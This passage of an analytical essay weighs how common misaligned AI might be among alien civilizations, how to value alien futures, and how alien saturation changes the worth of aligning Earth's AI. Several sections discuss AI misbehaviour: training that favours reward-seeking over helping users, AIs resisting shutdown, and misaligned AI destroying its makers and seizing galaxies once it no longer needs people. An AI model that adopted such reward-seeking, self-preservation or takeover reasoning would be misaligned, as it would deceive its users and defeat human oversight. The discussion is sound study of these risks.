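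Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In the wild, mutations arise without foresight and no one chooses which animals survive, whereas AI developers plan their changes and choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more control intelligent agents have over the process, the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfish creatures.

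Boudry and Friederich instead compare AIs to domestic animals. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry points out that people have bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could likewise select AIs for helpfulness. He thinks this would work even in a fierce commercial race, presumably because customers want helpful machines. He and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be seriously dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

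Hendrycks might answer that machines could become dangerous without natural selection. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Even if the argument is sound, it explains only why machines would resist being switched off and doesn't predict how they would use a galaxy's resources.

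Breeding can also go wrong, because breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be what they would want if they saw the whole result. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. A mismatch like this could be much harder to notice in machines cleverer than their makers.

Vallstrom agrees with Hendrycks that evolution would act on AIs but expects it to make them cooperative. In his example, hunters who share a large catch lose little, because they could not use all the meat themselves, and they survive later when others share with them. AIs with more resources than they needed could similarly gain from helping one another. Hendrycks and Vallstrom could both be right, because AIs that cooperated closely with one another might still take power from makers who had nothing left to offer them.

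Different civilizations may fit different accounts. A hive species with a single AI project could breed its machines carefully for centuries. A species with many rival companies might start out breeding its machines but end up keeping whichever ones won the most customers, like the developers Hendrycks describes.

### What training does to motives

Developers train AIs partly by reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

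An AI that wants to help its users and one that wants a high score usually behave alike, since a good grader rewards helpful work. Training may favour neither motive, just as selection need not favour a parent who loves her child over one who cares for it only to relieve her own distress. Developers could therefore end up with AIs that don't want what their users want, even if no AI ever had to compete for survival.

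When training tasks are varied, reward-seeking, or pursuing a high score, could spread further than narrower habits because it works in every task. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. A trick that works in only one environment becomes 5% more common, relative to other behaviour, in each round spent there. Reward-seeking works everywhere but gains only 1% a round. If all the rounds take place in one environment, the trick becomes far more common than reward-seeking. If the rounds are divided equally among ten environments, each environment's own trick gets 100 rounds and grows about 130-fold, while reward-seeking grows about 21,000-fold. A wish to help users would have the same advantage wherever graders rewarded real help, so variety alone does not determine whether it or reward-seeking spreads further.

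This reasoning may apply to any civilization that trains its machines by scoring them on many tasks, because it does not depend on human biology or on any particular computer. It also conflicts with Aldred's expectation that misaligned values would be spread almost evenly over the possibilities. If varied training tends to produce reward-seekers, misaligned machines from very different civilizations might resemble one another more than their makers did. It is less clear what they would do with a galaxy. A machine that only wanted a high score might need very little, or it might seize everything within reach to prevent anyone from ever lowering the score.

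Other civilizations may also lack anything like the human writing from which today's AIs learn concepts such as honesty. Intelligent bees that communicated by scent and kept no records would have nothing similar to train an AI on. Other species might copy their own brains into computers instead of training machines, and the copies would start with their makers' values, good or bad.

We cannot estimate m, the share of civilizations whose AI is misaligned, from these arguments, and we do not yet know the outcome even for our own civilization, the only one we can observe. That share would depend partly on how well each species tested its machines and how long it was willing to test them before relying on them. A civilization that tested its machines only on the kinds of cases it had trained them on could believe it had solved alignment when it had not. A long-lived species with a single government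 might test for a thousand years, while companies in a race might test for a few months.

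## How good a future under alien values would be

A civilization that tests its machines for a thousand years may pass on its values intact, but outsiders might wish it had failed. Whether its future would be good depends on the standard, and writers on the subject use at least three.

### Three yardsticks

Many standards judge a future by what humans would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, uses what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wanted to be. People might decide on reflection that they value strangeness, so this standard might count very strange futures as good, but it still starts from human minds.

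An impartial measure of how good a future is favours no species' point of view. The usual example is total welfare, which is the happiness of all beings that can feel, minus their suffering. An hour of the same happiness counts equally whether a human, an octopus or a machine feels it.

Other writers look for norms that many civilizations might share, such as keeping agreements and respecting one another's territory. A civilization does well by this standard if others would accept it as a neighbour.

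The same prediction about alien values can look good by one yardstick and poor by another.

| Predicted civilization | What humans would want on reflection | Total welfare | Shared norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest traders who make beautiful things but feel nothing | Perhaps some value | None | Good |
| Settlers who fill every galaxy they can reach with simple pleasure | Poor, if people want more than pleasure | Very good | Poor, if they take what others hold |
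| Affectionate families whose machines suffer as they work | Mixed | Bad, if the machines greatly outnumber the families | Good, if the norms cover only dealings between civilizations |
| A contented society that settles one star and leaves the rest alone | Good, but on a small scale | Positive but small | Good |

Kin and group selection might produce affectionate families, and competition in space might produce settlers. Someone who correctly predicted either outcome would still have to choose a standard for judging whether it was good.

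### Soares's ranking

In 2022 Soares ranked how good the future would be if different agents controlled the part of the universe we could reach. He put a superintelligence aligned with humans first, followed by humans who never built superintelligence, provided that nobody displaced them. Evolved aliens with their own aligned AI came third, far below first place, and misaligned AI came last.

The table shows the rough probabilities he gave for seven outcomes if humanity never builds superintelligence. The first set is for the case where humanity keeps control of its part of the universe, and the second allows for the chance that aliens or alien-built AI take over.

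| Outcome | Meaning | Humans keep control | Allowing for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as human civilizations everywhere with much better lives than today's | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
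| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

The last column combines humans (20%), evolved aliens (50%) and misaligned alien AI (30%), so we can infer what Soares expects of the aliens. If misaligned AI always led to one of the two Meh outcomes, an alien civilization would have about a 40% chance of a Pretty Good future and a 50% chance of a Meh one. Utopia and dystopia would each have about a 5% chance. Soares calls his numbers off-the-cuff, and they are best read as a summary of his opinions.

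Soares put the chance of utopia under aligned superintelligence at 100% after rounding. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* objects that an AI that does what people ask will not by itself bring moral progress, prevent catastrophic conflict, or protect wild animals and digital minds. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because he assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want.

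He has several reasons for ranking aliens above misaligned AI. Natural selection favored humans and aliens who left descendants, so he expects aliens' motives to overlap more with ours than would those of a machine that developers trained to become intelligent as fast as possible. Aliens, like humans, have probably also had to live in societies. He expects misaligned AI to want something simpler and to fill space with copies of it. This argument is weaker because developers train today's AIs on human writing, which no alien species has learned from.

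Overlap with human values also carries a risk, because an alien that cares about minds could make them miserable instead of happy. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to care which they are. Soares therefore expects conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst of the futures that non-humans create, but he guesses that the bad ones are fairly rare.

He ranks humans above aliens partly because he thinks wide sympathy depends on an unusual history. Our ancestors needed allies outside their families, could not calculate what each kindness would gain them, and became powerful before natural selection had time to narrow their sympathies again. Species without this combination might trade with us only because they could not safely kill us.

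Soares judges futures by what humans would want on reflection. He defends this standard against the charge of narrow-mindedness by arguing that concern for strangers of every kind is itself a human value, which we should keep whether or not aliens share it. He imagines ant-like people who would lay their eggs in our corpses if treaties did not stop them, and he thinks humans should be fond of them anyway. He would prefer a universe with such neighbours to one that humans had to themselves. But he expects most of the value in a shared universe to come from the humans and from the dealings between the two species, so he would not give away human galaxies to make the shares equal.

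### Whether advanced aliens would feel anything

Soares doubts that most advanced aliens are sentient (able to have feelings or experiences). Assuming his understanding of consciousness contains no huge mistakes, he puts the chance that many such species are sentient at between a quarter and a third. He thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that it does contain a huge mistake. If we treat the question as a coin toss in that case, the overall chance is about one in three.

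His argument starts with an imaginary machine that tries random actions and resets time whenever they fail to produce a chosen result. Anyone watching would see only the successful attempt. If the chosen result were a universe full of paperclips, the machine would seem to outwit every opponent, although it never thought or felt anything. Nobody can build such a machine, but the thought experiment shows that achieving difficult goals does not logically require conscious experience.

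It does not show that evolution would often produce capable minds without conscious experience. A brain cannot reset time, so it has to learn, remember and decide what to attend to, and consciousness may come with doing those things well. Soares thinks human consciousness instead depends on accidents of our evolutionary history, but he has not published the full theory behind this claim.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and its economic effects, cites octopuses as evidence that consciousness is probably not a rare accident. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple animal that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved separately in both lineages.

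Soares would question whether an octopus's behaviour shows that it is conscious. He asks us to imagine that people silently say "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and that this inner remark is what matters morally. A dog sneezes for the same reasons we do, but that would not show that it makes the remark. Similarly, an octopus that guards an injured arm might have the useful response without the feeling. This is a good reason for caution, though it is easier to believe that an animal can sneeze without an inner remark than that it can undergo long-lasting changes in what it seeks and avoids without feeling anything.

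Whether a civilization has feelings matters enormously for total welfare, because one without feelings adds nothing to it. It matters less by the other two standards. Soares thinks humans might decide on reflection that they value an unfeeling species with a rich history and fascinating conversation. An unfeeling species could also keep every treaty it signed.

### The case for valuing unaligned minds more highly

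Barnett argues that anyone who cares about total welfare has no clear reason to prefer a future under human values to one under misaligned AI. Leading theories of consciousness describe ways of processing information that machines could share, so he thinks sophisticated AIs may well be conscious whatever their goals. An AI might enjoy making paperclips as a person enjoys owning an expensive watch. Both goals seem arbitrary, but the enjoyment would add to total welfare in either case.

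He adds that few humans aim at total welfare. Most would rather leave wild places alone than use them to support as many happy minds as possible, and people have bred huge numbers of farm animals mainly to eat them. AIs trained on human writing might share our moral concepts and take welfare more seriously than we do.

A reader of Barnett's essay replied that deliberate efforts to create good lives could matter far more than happiness that arises as a side effect. Suppose a civilization devotes 1% of its resources to creating the best lives it can, and this produces 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as its ordinary economy. The 1% then produces about 10 times as much welfare as everything else. On this view, we should ask how many agents in each future would want to create good lives for their own sake.

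A second reader used a simple model to argue that humans have the advantage here. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, humans hold a thousand of them equally, and we know that one of the thousand is concern for total welfare. An AI aligned with humans would give that outlook a weight of one in a thousand. If a misaligned AI's outlooks were drawn at random from the million, the expected weight for that outlook would be one in a million.

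Barnett answered that we do not know the values of future human generations either, and that few people worry about being replaced by their grandchildren. The reader thought that future humans would share much more of our background than an AI would. The model also treats an AI's outlooks as random, but Barnett denies that they would be. If AIs learned their outlooks from us, the thousandfold advantage could almost disappear.

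Both sides could still be too optimistic about misaligned AI. Pain evolved because it is useful for controlling behaviour, and an AI that did not care about suffering might use pain to control vast numbers of workers. Very intelligent workers might not need pain to learn, but fear or stress could still make them more productive. A future full of conscious machines could then have much lower total welfare than one full of paperclips.

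### Handing control to a simulated civilization

In 2018 Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the universe than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He guessed that successors with good values of their own might recover 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but thought more study could move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

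He warned against two mistakes. People who compare AIs to our children tend to assume that whatever AIs do will be wonderful, but an AI might be more like a corporation that spreads through space maximizing something like profit. People may also go from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of its plans, though we can object to cruelty towards a machine without wanting it to control a galaxy.

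Christiano's main example of a good successor is a civilization that evolves inside a computer. Humans would simulate a planet like Earth until intelligent life appeared, stop the simulation shortly before its people reached our level of technology, and then tell them about the real world and put them in charge. They would think much faster than we do and would not depend on a fragile planet, so he thought they might face less danger from AI than we do.

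The moral argument for this plan is the golden rule. If we traded places with the aliens, we would want them to give us a chance instead of gambling with extinction. Christiano finds this persuasive if the simulated people come from the same range of possible civilizations that we do. If every civilization followed the plan, each would give up its own world and get another, and none would have to take the 10% risk.

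Some civilizations would accept a new world but would not give up their own for others. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and handing over control only if they would have done the same for others. If one civilization in ten passed, humans would need to simulate about ten to find a suitable one. He adds that we might be in such a test ourselves, which would give even selfish people a reason to pass it.

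Suppose that 30% of the civilizations in a group of cooperators align their own AI, 60% hand over control to another member, and 10% fail. Each handover starts the process again, so the chance that control eventually reaches an aligned AI is

0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 75%

If one handover in ten mistakenly went to a civilization that would never align its AI, the chance would fall to 0.3 / (1 − 0.54), or about 65%. The scheme therefore depends on how well each civilization can predict what the next one will do.

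One critic thought this might be as hard as alignment, because we know so little about how alien societies work. We would also have to predict what the simulated people would do after running their own simulations. We could not run the whole process and watch, because their computers would run inside ours and would have to be smaller. Christiano replied that we could rerun their history under many conditions, show them fake results from their supposed simulations, and ask some of them to explain the others.

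These checks would help, but people who suspected a test would have a strong reason to behave well until it was over. Power could also change them, as it has changed many humans. Christiano regards the plan as a fallback and strongly prefers aligned AI, which would leave humans free to hand over control later.

### Norms of a cosmic host

Christiano's plan relies on a norm that simulated and real civilizations would both follow. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) suggests that norms may exist at the scale of the whole cosmos. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos, which might be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and an infinite universe almost certainly contains advanced civilizations.

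Bostrom describes several ways members of the host might come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop similar preferences, perhaps because their AI advisers gave them similar advice. Neighbours might work out rules as human countries do, and members too far apart to meet might predict one another's choices and adjust their own. He also says that nearly all alignment failures might push AIs towards the same goals, so that misaligned AIs from different worlds would agree.

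He thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might one day be able to reward or punish us or our successors. Morality may also require some deference to others. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. If there are moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

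The host might not rank futures as humans would. Bostrom thinks it would care less about a new superintelligence's particular goals than about whether it cooperates and how much it wants. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI aligned with them might want relatively little. But a misaligned AI that needed only one star would want even less, and the host might welcome it even if it had killed its makers. The host would presumably object to a misaligned AI that wanted everything, unless the host's own members wanted the same thing.

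According to a 2026 critique, the idea depends on five assumptions that build on one another: that advanced civilizations are rational in some shared sense, that they can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos at large, that some of those preferences give us reasons to act, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%.

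The assumption of coordination seems especially doubtful. Messages between distant civilizations take so long that bargaining may be impossible, and neighbours could monitor each other only near their shared border. The critic also distinguishes norms from domination. If a strong civilization can impose a rule on a weak one with almost no effort, the weak one has a reason to be careful but not obviously a moral reason to obey.

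The same critic proposes five norms that might suit many kinds of reflective, cooperative minds:

- Keep an accurate picture of the world.
- Give some weight to every being that matters morally.
- Make the prevention of extreme suffering a priority.
- Cooperate with others whose choices are linked to one's own.
- Avoid irreversible harm.

An accurate picture of the world would help almost any agent, but concern for everyone's suffering would not. That norm may be on the list because it is popular among the people who write about such questions. A civilization could follow all five norms and still have no friendship, play or sense of wonder. Humans might find its future disappointing even if no other civilization had any complaint about it.

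### Serving others' values for evidential reasons

Civilizations that can never communicate might still have a reason to help one another. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its acts cause, whereas one that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms, and each can keep 1 unit of money or send 3 units to the other. The copies will almost certainly make the same choice, so a copy that decides to send money can expect to receive 3 units, even though its decision does not cause the other copy to send any.

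Oesterheld applies this reasoning to agents too far away to contact. If the universe is large enough, it contains many beings who think about such choices much as we do but have different values. If we promote their values here, that is evidence that they will promote ours where they are. Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

For example, civilizations with values A and B might be equally common, and each might be able to give up c units of what it values to provide b units of what the other values. When an A civilization decides to help, it learns that B civilizations are more likely to help, which is good for A's values. It also learns that other A civilizations are more likely to pay the cost. On balance, helping is good news if

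k × b > c

where k is the strength of the evidence about B civilizations divided by the strength of the evidence about A civilizations. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in decision-making taking the place of relatedness. If k is 0.5, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost, and if k is 0.1, more than ten times.

Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, guesses that k is at least 0.1 between humans with different values. He would be surprised if the argument justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. If that limit holds, an alien future worth 0.1 by our values and 1 by the aliens' own would count for at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

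The weight for misaligned AIs should probably be lower, because their minds and the decisions they face are likely to be less like ours. This is a reason to rank aliens above misaligned AIs that does not depend on whether either would create anything humans enjoy.

The argument has no force for people who accept causal decision theory or who do not care what happens in places they can never affect. It also works only if the distant beings reason in a similar way, and a human's decision may be almost no evidence about an intelligent bee's. Finnveden also notes that evidential reasoners can influence only what they have not yet learned, because once we knew what the aliens had chosen, our own choice would no longer be evidence about it.

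We also risk counting the same reason twice. A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether someone who already cared about aliens because of the golden rule should care more because of evidential cooperation. Christiano answered that the golden rule comes before any detailed theory of values or decisions. If decision theory turned out to explain its appeal, the rule would be weaker evidence that we value aliens for their own sake.

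### Whether reflection leads to the same morality

The three yardsticks would largely agree if every civilization that thought long enough arrived at the same morality. Humans and aliens would then want the same things on reflection, and the shared norms would include whatever was right. One reason to doubt this convergence is Street's argument that reflection has to start from values a species already holds.

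*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether future humans will agree on the best use of the universe. It compares the task to an expedition to a small, distant island. People might succeed if they all came to the correct moral view and were motivated to act on it. But if there is a correct view that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, it may be too strange to motivate those who find it. If there is no such view, people who start with different values have little reason to reach exactly the same one.

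Agreement among today's moral thinkers is weak evidence that reflection leads people to the same moral views. They read the same books and want one another's respect, so some of their agreement may be conformity. Their differences may also seem small only because nobody can yet act on them at full scale. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement can both support hospitals but would want to use a galaxy very differently.

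Moorhouse and MacAskill think a great future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade. For example, one group might care mostly about the beauty of the nearest stars and another about creating as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the second group traded its claim to the nearby stars for a thousand distant galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority with good values could achieve a lot this way.

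Trade can also make things worse if it allows threats. Someone who wanted more territory might threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds, and this threat would work best against those who cared most about suffering. Between civilizations, there may be no court to forbid such threats and no way to check whether bargains are kept. Evidential cooperation could replace some trades but would probably provide much less than a real market.

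Buhler's argument about expansion-friendly values raises a different doubt. Even if careful reflection always leads to the same values, the groups that control the most territory may be those that reflected least, and early value lock-in could end reflection before it reaches them.

A participant in one online discussion argued that even modest doubts about convergence favour a human future. Suppose there is a 20% chance that concern for total welfare is peculiar to humans, and otherwise every advanced civilization comes to share it. If a future with that concern is worth 1 and one without it is worth 0, a human future is worth 1 either way, while an alien future is worth 0.8 on average. Another participant replied that other considerations could easily outweigh so small an advantage. The example also assumes that humans would come to care about total welfare, which is far from certain, and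 it ignores the possibility that some aliens might become kinder than we are.

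## What the predictions do to the worth of aligning Earth's AI

If humanity fails to align its AI, the AI might settle the galaxies within our reach and keep everyone else out. Or it might destroy humanity and never leave the solar system, so that those galaxies remain free for aliens who arrive later. Alien values matter only in the second case, because an AI that expands leaves aliens none of those galaxies.

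### A formula for the comparison

Let one unit be all the resources that a civilization from Earth would hold if it expanded. Let H, M and A be the value that aligned AI, misaligned AI and aliens would each produce per unit. Let q be the chance that a misaligned AI expands. The saturation, r, is the share of the resources that aliens would eventually use if nobody from Earth did.

An aligned AI that expands produces H. A misaligned AI leads to M with probability q and otherwise to rA, so the average is qM + (1 − q)rA. Alignment is worth the difference, which we can write as

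q(H − M) + (1 − q)(H − rA)

Suppose H is 1, M is 0, A is 0.9, r is 0.84 and q is 0.5. The first term is 0.5. Since rA is 0.756, the second is 0.5 × (1 − 0.756), or about 0.12. Alignment is therefore worth about 0.62, compared with 1 if there are no aliens. Even if aliens would use every galaxy as well as we would, alignment would still be worth 0.5, because half of all misaligned AIs would reach the galaxies before the aliens did.

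Soares's estimate of the distance to aliens supports the first term. He expects the nearest advanced aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, and he doubts that any have a head start, in years, greater than their distance in light-years. On these estimates, a civilization from Earth could be the first to reach a sphere around Earth about 250 million light-years in radius. If our AI is misaligned and expands, it will take that sphere, however friendly the aliens beyond it are.

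The value of q is mostly guesswork. Riché uses 0.5 and gives several reasons why it should be below 1. An AI could destroy humanity more easily than it could do so and survive, because it needs factories and power stations to keep running and may learn to do intellectual work before manual work. Developers may also train AIs not to care about their own survival. And AIs might fight one another so fast that they have little time to think. But an AI that wanted to expand and could plan ahead would wait until it could manage without people, which suggests a higher q.

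The table shows how the result changes when one or two of the inputs do.

| Change to the example | Worth of alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| No aliens (r = 0) | 1.00 |
| Misaligned AI nearly always expands (q = 0.9) | 0.92 |
| Our values erode later (H = 0.5) | 0.12 |
| Our values and the aliens' erode equally (H = 0.5, A = 0.45) | 0.31 |
| Misaligned AI produces some value (M = 0.3) | 0.47 |
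| Misaligned AI produces suffering (M = −0.5) | 0.87 |
| Alien futures are poor (A = 0.1) | 0.96 |
| Alien futures are worse than nothing (A = −0.5) | 1.21 |

Value erosion after a successful alignment would lower H. It would do the most damage if it affected only us, since aliens would then have made better use of the same galaxies. If competition eroded every civilization's values, A would fall too.

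Selection among AIs could raise M if it produced something like human kindness, as Millidge suggests, or lower M if suffering workers were more productive.

In the extreme case, competition would bring aligned AI, misaligned AI and aliens to the same final values, so each would produce the same value v per unit of resources. The formula then reduces to (1 − q)(1 − r)v, or 0.08v in the example. Alignment would matter only because an aligned AI would use a few galaxies that nobody else would have reached.

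### The grabby aliens model

Estimates of r come from models of how civilizations appear and spread. Hanson and three co-authors proposed the best-known model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Its "grabby" civilizations expand fast, last long and are visible from afar. The model has three parameters: how fast grabby civilizations expand, how often they appear, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises over time.

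The third parameter depends on how many "hard steps", such as the origin of life, evolution has to complete. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is about 64 times as likely to produce intelligent life.

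We should therefore expect most intelligent life to appear late, on planets orbiting long-lived stars. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and some red dwarf stars will burn for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, humanity seems to have appeared very early.

Hanson and colleagues think grabby civilizations explain this by setting a deadline. Once they fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so every civilization like ours has to appear early. In their model, our descendants would meet a grabby civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years, by which time each such civilization would hold between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies. If that is right, r is probably high, since aliens would eventually take almost anything we left.

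### Is our early arrival evidence of aliens?

Friederich and Wenmackers object to this inference. They first argue that grabby civilizations that take over in the future cannot cause us to have appeared early. Hanson could reply that a future takeover still makes our early date less surprising, which is enough for the date to count as evidence.

Friederich and Wenmackers then compare the argument to the doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will die out fairly soon because we would otherwise be among the earliest humans. Both arguments depend heavily on the starting odds. Suppose 100 civilizations like ours will ever exist if grabby ones take over, 10,000 will exist if they do not, and ours is among the first 100. A civilization picked at random is certain to be among the first 100 if there is a takeover and has a 1% chance if there is not. Being this early therefore favours a takeover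 by 100 to 1. But if the starting odds were 1,000 to 1 against a takeover, the updated odds would still be 10 to 1 against.

To set the starting odds fairly, we would have to know which planets will be habitable and for how long, but not when we live. Friederich and Wenmackers doubt that anyone can say what a person with such knowledge should believe. They also show that the same kind of argument can support the opposite conclusion. If grabby civilizations are going to fill the universe, most intelligent beings will belong to one and live much later than we do. The fact that we live early and outside one would then be evidence against such a takeover.

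Tristan Cook reached a similar result using a different method in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Cook applied the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly. Under this assumption, we reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, here those in intelligent civilizations. Cook found that someone who accepts it should be about 85% confident that no grabby civilization will ever appear in the region we could affect. The result reverses if we are certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson responded in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. They disagree partly about how to estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left.

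Aliens might also be expanding quietly, as Friederich and Wenmackers suggest. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that the grabby aliens model limits how common expanding civilizations can be, but rejects the assumption that we would see them. If expansion is quiet, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that our neighbourhood is unoccupied, and aliens might claim more of the resources we leave. But r counts only resources that aliens use, so a galaxy they only patrolled would not increase it.

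### Why some estimates of r are so high

The highest estimates of r, from Lukas Finnveden in 2019 and from Cook, rely mainly on the self-indication assumption or on decision theories with similar practical consequences, and do not depend on Hanson's argument from our early date. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. A large enough universe contains more copies of our civilization if civilizations are common, so the assumption raises our estimate of how common they are to the limit that the empty sky imposes.

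Finnveden calculated that, on average, other civilizations would already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived. Without us, they would eventually take around 70% of the rest. That leaves about 1.5% of the reachable universe that nobody else would ever use. Riché uses a slightly lower figure from the same work and sets r at 64%.

Aliens would miss some of the space we leave unclaimed because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of their reach. According to Finnveden, a civilization that appeared 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume we can, and one that appears 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume we can.

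Cook simulated a wide range of possible universes, varying the number of hard steps, the lifetimes of habitable planets and other unknowns. In the simulated universe that best fits the evidence, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe. A grabby civilization from Earth would get only about 0.1% of the region it could affect, though that would include at least 100,000 galaxies.

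Cook argues that a person who wants to do as much good as possible should plan for a different universe, one with fewer rivals, because there is more to gain there. In that universe, only about 150 grabby civilizations appear in the same volume, and one from Earth would fill about half the space it could fill alone. Riché averaged over Cook's universes in this way and got an r of 84%. He got the figure by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so it is less precise than it looks.

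Riché also suggests two corrections. Some stars would burn out before aliens reached their galaxies, which he guesses would reduce 84% to about 79%. But Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so another species might develop technology after us, which would raise r even if there are no aliens. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that other lineages would often evolve a culture that accumulates technology. A replacement species is also much less likely if an AI destroys the whole biosphere than if a pandemic kills only humans.

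### What decision theory has to do with it

Riché's figures of 64% and 84% assume evidential decision theory. He uses a cautious version, in which our choices are evidence only about the choices of our exact copies, who have the same thoughts and evidence. Such copies would exist if the universe were large enough. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that a person's nearest copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away.

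Suppose we think two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, no aliens ever reach our part of space, so r is 0. In the crowded kind, r is 0.9 and we would get only a tenth as much territory, but there are 100 times as many copies of us.

A causal decision theorist cares about the territory that our own civilization could get, and so gives the empty universe a weight of 1 and the crowded one a weight of 0.1. The weighted average of r is

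(1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 1.1 ≈ 0.08

An evidential decision theorist also counts the territory of the copies, who will choose as we do. The crowded universe then has a weight of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the average is

(1 × 0 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.82

Both people have the same evidence and beliefs, but one should act as if aliens would take very little of what we leave and the other as if they would take most of it. The table applies Riché's estimates to the original example.

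| Decision theory | Source of the estimate | r | Worth of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Finnveden | At most 0.01 | Over 0.99 |
| Causal | Cook | At most 0.50 | 0.775 or more |
| Evidential, exact copies | Finnveden | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Evidential, exact copies | Cook | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption would think the crowded universe 100 times as likely, because it contains 100 times as many observers like us. They would then give it a weight of 10, the same as an evidential decision theorist would. The low causal figures in the table therefore apply only to people who reject both the self-indication assumption and evidential reasoning.

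Riché thinks that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow the evidential one, since far more is at stake if it is true. With a million copies, even 1% confidence in evidential theory would give it about 10,000 times the weight of causal theory. Many people would distrust this reasoning, because it would have us follow almost any theory that implied enough copies.

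### What happens to other priorities

In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) combines saturation with similarity, which is the value other civilizations produce per unit of resources as a fraction of what ours would produce. He puts similarity at 90%. Multiplying this by the 84% for saturation gives about 75%, so if no civilization ever spread from Earth, aliens would replace about three-quarters of the lost value.

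Let S be the chance that Earth produces a space-faring civilization and p the chance that such a civilization is aligned. Riché counts an aligned civilization as worth 1 and a misaligned one as worth 0. The expected value of the future is

U = S × p + (1 − S) × C

Here C is the value that aliens would produce in our place, or 0.75p. He compares three kinds of work.

- Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic raises S without changing p. Each unit of S is worth p − C, which is 0.25p instead of p. The work therefore loses 75% of its worth.
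- Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding leaves the galaxies to aliens. This is worth C, whereas it would be worth nothing if there were no aliens.
- Making an expanding civilization aligned instead of misaligned is worth 1 whatever aliens would do, because in either case they do not get the galaxies.

Raising a probability from 50% to 51% usually takes much less effort than raising one from 1% to 2%. Riché allows for this by multiplying each result by P(1 − P), where P is the probability targeted by the work. The next table applies his formulas with this adjustment and assumes that every aligned AI and half of misaligned AIs expand. The results are the same whether the chance of alignment is 50% or 1%.

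| Kind of work | Worth if aliens recover nothing | Worth if aliens make up 75% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a civilization that will expand | 100% | 100% |
| Preventing other causes of extinction | 50% | 12.5% |
| Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 37.5% |
| Half alignment, half preventing extinction | 75% | 56% |

Alignment gains relative priority even though its absolute worth may fall. The earlier formula gave a fall from 1 to 0.62, but the table shows none because its first row covers only AIs that would have expanded anyway. Alignment also saves civilizations that would otherwise have destroyed themselves and left their galaxies to aliens, and the presence of aliens reduces the worth of saving them.

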